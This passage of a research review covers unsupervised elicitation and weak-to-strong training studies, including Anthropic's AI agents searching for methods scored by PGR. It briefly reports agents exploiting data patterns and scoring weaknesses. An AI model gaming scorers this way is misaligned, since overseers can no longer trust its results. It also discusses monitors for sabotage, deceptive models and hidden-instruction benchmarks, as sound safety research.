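Someone who wants to detect sabotage will have plenty of harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues imitated this with sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences secretly downloaded and ran dummy malware. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one; guessing would do so 50% of the time.

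When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, none of the unsupervised methods scored above 75%. The easy-to-hard classifier doesn't use these examples, so the imbalance didn't affect it. It was trained on comparisons of numbers, yet it scored 87% at detecting malware with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it scored only 67%.

The unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data. In a shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to features such as length. But imbalance didn't always hurt performance. On maths problems, CCS did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, but much worse when every solution was right.

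For the last test, they mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to liberty. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions. They measured the share of the variation in each method's scores that came from the maths. A method that was equally confident about both would get 50%, and an ideal one would get close to 100%. Every method got less than 60%, including some that judged the maths well.

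The methods failed in different ways. Some had only learned to tell maths from politics, while bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. The model may have slightly favoured those answers at first, and feeding its own labels back to it in later rounds could have made it favour them consistently.

### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues hoped to do better by finding many candidate features and combining them, since truth might be among them even if it wasn't the most salient. They combined up to 256 classifiers, giving each a positive or negative weight depending on whether it agreed with those already in the group. They also tried combining unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard training, using the unlabelled data to find candidate concepts and the easy questions to rule out the wrong ones. One version gave the most weight to the classifiers that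 did best on the easy questions.

On the political comments, the only methods that followed accuracy more than political leaning were combinations of classifiers built from the main directions of variation in the model's activity. These combinations didn't do the same for the sexually explicit comments, and no method did well on all three challenges. The researchers also tried a fix from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which adjusts CCS so that features unrelated to truth should stand out less, but it made little difference to the problem of the professor's opinion.

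They did not run ICM itself, which was too slow, or any method that retrains the whole model. Their Llama models are also well behind the strongest current ones. A stronger model might represent truth more clearly, but it would presumably also represent what people believe more clearly. With any model, these methods would produce a full set of confident labels for a task that people can't judge, whether or not they had found the right concept.

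### Elicitation beside oversight

In a 2024 talk, Jan Leike, who worked on both OpenAI's weak-supervisor experiment and ICM, described the general problem as a yes-or-no question whose correct answer nobody can look up, such as whether anyone came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) distinguishes two approaches to such questions. Scalable oversight builds on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. Generalization relies on the model to extend what it learned from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. ICM goes further by leaving out the supervised tasks.

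The two approaches can support each other. Wen and colleagues suggest that people write the principles an assistant should follow, use ICM to label which answers follow them, and then use oversight methods to check whether the model has understood the principles as intended. Oversight has limits here too. In an experiment Leike describes, AI critics became better at finding bugs in code, but it was unclear whether they helped people judge the code more accurately.

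Leike also argues that better elicitation would help against deceptive models. Developers use models to grade and monitor other models, and if spotting a trick is easier than carrying one out, a monitor that uses its full knowledge should catch an agent of similar ability. But the monitor has to look for the right thing, and the tests with rare malware suggest that this is hard to arrange without labels. Canavan and colleagues note that their work doesn't cover models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

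Leike proposes measuring progress without correct labels by tampering with a model's answers. Someone deliberately adds a flaw to an answer, which very probably makes it worse, even if nobody knows how good the original was. A good judge should then prefer the original. It is difficult to make the flaws resemble the ones that models really produce. Tampering could also test whether a judge follows the truth or popular belief, if someone replaced correct statements with common misconceptions, but only with misconceptions that somebody has already recognised.

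## Anthropic's automated search for weak-to-strong methods

People designed all the weak-supervision and elicitation methods described so far, usually by trying one idea at a time. In April 2026, a group that included two of the researchers behind ICM gave this work to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The researchers chose this problem because a program can score any solution by its PGR, the share of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a fully supervised student that the method closes.

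### Three tests and a human baseline

The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an old model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer base model with 4 billion. A training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas. Each test used questions with two possible answers, and the researchers held back two sets of questions for scoring. One set resembled the training questions, and the other came from a different source or was harder.

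| Test | What the student judges | Training and similar test questions | Different or harder test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Whether a solution is right | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding | Whether a program is right | TACO, easy to medium | TACO, medium-hard to very hard |

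Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The first method trained the student on all the weak labels, and the second used only the labels the teacher was confident about. The third was a form of unsupervised elicitation based on the student's answers before any training. The fourth used reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that would help the teacher judge. On the chat test, the best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23. OpenAI's students had also done poorly at predicting people's preferences.

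### Nine agents and 800 hours

Each agent had its own workspace and the code for the baselines, and could read the others' findings on a shared forum. It had no correct labels and sent its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. In a comparison run without separate directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human baseline.

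With separate directions, the agents reached 0.97 on the chat test within five days. They used a total of 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000. The agents also exploited patterns in the data and weaknesses in the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the entries where they caught this.

The comparison with people is uneven because the two researchers tuned known methods for a week, while the agents could invent new ones and request scores without limit. Unlimited scoring can inflate the best result even without cheating. Suppose the gap between teacher and ceiling is 10 percentage points, and random variation in training gives a method's accuracy a standard deviation of 1 point. Its PGR then has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the best of 100 runs will typically be about 0.25 above the method's average. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become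 a validation set, the data developers use to choose between methods.

One of the discovered methods gives some reason to take this seriously. It trains the student first on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. It scored 0.68, while the baseline that used only confident labels scored at most 0.23. The second stage may matter a great deal, but some of the difference could come from choosing settings by their test scores.

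### Correcting the teacher with the student's own opinion

Another method, the EM posterior, scored 0.78. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard way to estimate something hidden, here the correct answers, by alternating between two steps. For the chat test it works like this:

1. The program asks the untrained base model which of two replies is better, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. The average of these answers is the prior, the model's opinion before it takes the teacher's label into account.
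2. It estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of pairs. The estimate depends on how confident the teacher is, how strongly the base model leans one way, whether its opinion changes with the prompt, and whether the two models agree.
3. It combines the prior with the teacher's label to get a corrected probability for each reply.
4. It trains the student on these probabilities. The student's predictions then help to re-estimate the teacher's errors and correct the labels again. The program goes through this cycle twice.

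The third step uses Bayes' rule. Say the teacher prefers reply B. If p is the base model's probability that A is better, then the corrected probability is

P(A is better) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where a is how often the teacher picks B when A is really better, and b is how often it picks B when B is better. With invented numbers and a base model that gives A an 80% chance, the result depends heavily on the teacher's reliability:

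| Teacher on pairs like this | Picks B when A is better (a) | Picks B when B is better (b) | Corrected chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 5% | 95% | 17% |
| Often wrong | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 80% |

A reliable teacher overrules the base model, while a guessing teacher changes nothing.

The error rates a and b are hard to estimate without correct answers. The program chooses the values that make the teacher's labels most likely, given the base model's predictions. Suppose the base model makes near-certain predictions on 1,000 pairs and the teacher's labels differ on 300 of them. The program will estimate that the teacher is wrong about 30% of the time on such pairs. It would produce the same estimate if the teacher were right about all 300 and the base model had learned a common misconception, and it would then train the student to repeat that misconception.

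The method therefore relies heavily on judgements the base model already has from pretraining. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also predict when a weak teacher is right, but they train their trust function on correct answers to other questions. The EM posterior checks the teacher only against the base model's judgements.

The teacher may still have been useful. The elicitation baseline also relied on the student's own answers, and it scored no more than 0.23. Either the weak labels supplied much of the improvement, or the agents found a better way to elicit the base model's own answers. Running the EM posterior with random labels in place of the teacher's would help distinguish these explanations.

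Other successful methods also relied on what the student already represented. One that scored 0.93 begins with Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a truth-like direction in a model's internal activity without using labels. The method then uses the teacher's labels to choose which end of that direction means "better" and which examples get more weight. Finally, it adjusts the student to favour confident answers that stay the same when the two replies swap places. Another method, which scored 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's internal representation of the data.

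Research done by people supports the same conclusion. In a mathematics experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the teacher solved only 4.3% of the test problems, while the student, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved 18.9% before training. The student's score rose to 26.6% after training on the teacher's most trusted solutions to other problems, 26.0% after training on randomly chosen solutions from the same teacher, and 27.4% after training on correct answers. A teacher this weak can hardly have taught the student much mathematics, so most of the improvement probably came from abilities the student already had.

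### What transferred

To see whether the agents' methods worked beyond the chat test, Wen and colleagues applied two of the best to mathematics and coding. They allowed new settings for each test but no changes to the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate for code.

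The mathematics result is the best evidence that the agents found methods that generalize beyond one dataset. But two methods and two new tests are a small sample, and all three tests used the same pair of models.

A high PGR can also hide poor performance by both the student and the ceiling model on unfamiliar questions. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) separates the effect of weak labels from the effect of unfamiliar data, for reward models trained on one set of preferences and tested on another. With ordinary training, using weak labels instead of correct ones lowered accuracy on the new data by 1.15 percentage points. The best method cut this loss to 0.23 points, but much of its remaining shortfall came from the change of dataset and would have persisted even with correct labels from the old dataset.

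The researchers then tried the EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data about which replies people find helpful. The best version gained 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the EM posterior had scored 0.78 on the chat test, well below the record of 0.97.

Wen and colleagues explain that the base model's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, if the base model gave A a 52% chance instead of 80%, A would end up at only 38% even with the teacher that is often wrong, and the student would still learn to prefer B. They suspect that having the model choose between "A" and "B" with a single token failed to bring out what it knew. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences. This is plausible because the Claude 4 Sonnet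 base model had produced useful preference labels in the ICM experiments, although on different data. More generally, the researchers think that the agents' methods exploit features of particular datasets and models, and work elsewhere only if those features are present.

### Searching with several benchmarks

Wen and colleagues recommended that future searches use several datasets and then test the results on new ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Their agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small models to behave better in ten respects, such as lying less under pressure. The score was how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the training closed, so it isn't the same as PGR.

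When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. One team tried to make a model ignore instructions hidden in the data it was processing. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the team was optimising for, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. When the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, their top methods for all ten problems also beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark.

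Even then, the top-ranked methods did little or no better than middling ones. Chen and colleagues had an AI auditor try to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, using methods from different places in the rankings. For deception, the audit score (lower is better) was 8.1 for one of the worst methods, 5.4 for a middling one and 5.7 for the winner. For hidden instructions, the scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1, in the same order. The researchers don't treat this as a firm result, because they audited only four methods for each of two problems. If the pattern holds, the last part of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 may also have mattered less than it appears.

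Most of these methods again relied on abilities the model already had. The rules banned training data from stronger models, and 74% of the 1,601 proposed methods used the target model's own outputs.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus. A weaker model can therefore help train a stronger one. But Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit used to measure its success, and the audit covered only problems that people already knew how to look for.

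### What a PGR near 1 would prove

In the April study, the ceiling was a 4-billion-parameter model's performance on questions whose answers people already knew, so even a PGR of 1 wouldn't show that weak supervision can bring out knowledge that people lack.

Wen and colleagues made sure that the student couldn't solve the tests just by memorising its pretraining data. Pretraining leakage is still possible, because that data included a great deal of text in which people judge replies, solutions and programs.

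The score also depends on an answer key, which is used to train the ceiling model and mark each submission. If people supplied those answers and shared a misconception, the search could favour the wrong method. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of questions, and the ceiling model learns these errors and scores 100%. With a teacher at 60%, a student that always gives the true answer scores 90% and gets a PGR of 0.75, while a student that predicts what people would say gets a PGR of 1. Agents searching for the highest score would keep the second student's method.

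*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, argues more generally that if nobody can evaluate the task that matters, nobody can directly measure whether training on an easier task has generalised to it. It also argues that optimising for human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Anthropic hopes that methods which work across domains could train agents to judge vaguer work, such as research planning. The April results are a reason to try this, but researchers could not calculate a PGR to check whether it had worked.

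Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes. The first is tasks that experts can judge reliably but other people can't. Non-experts could supply the weak labels and experts could do the scoring, which would test whether a method copies ordinary human mistakes. The second is research completed after a model's training data ends, because the researchers would know the results but the model couldn't have read them. A high PGR on either would be much stronger evidence than 0.97 on the chat test, though the experts' misconceptions could still be in the answer key.
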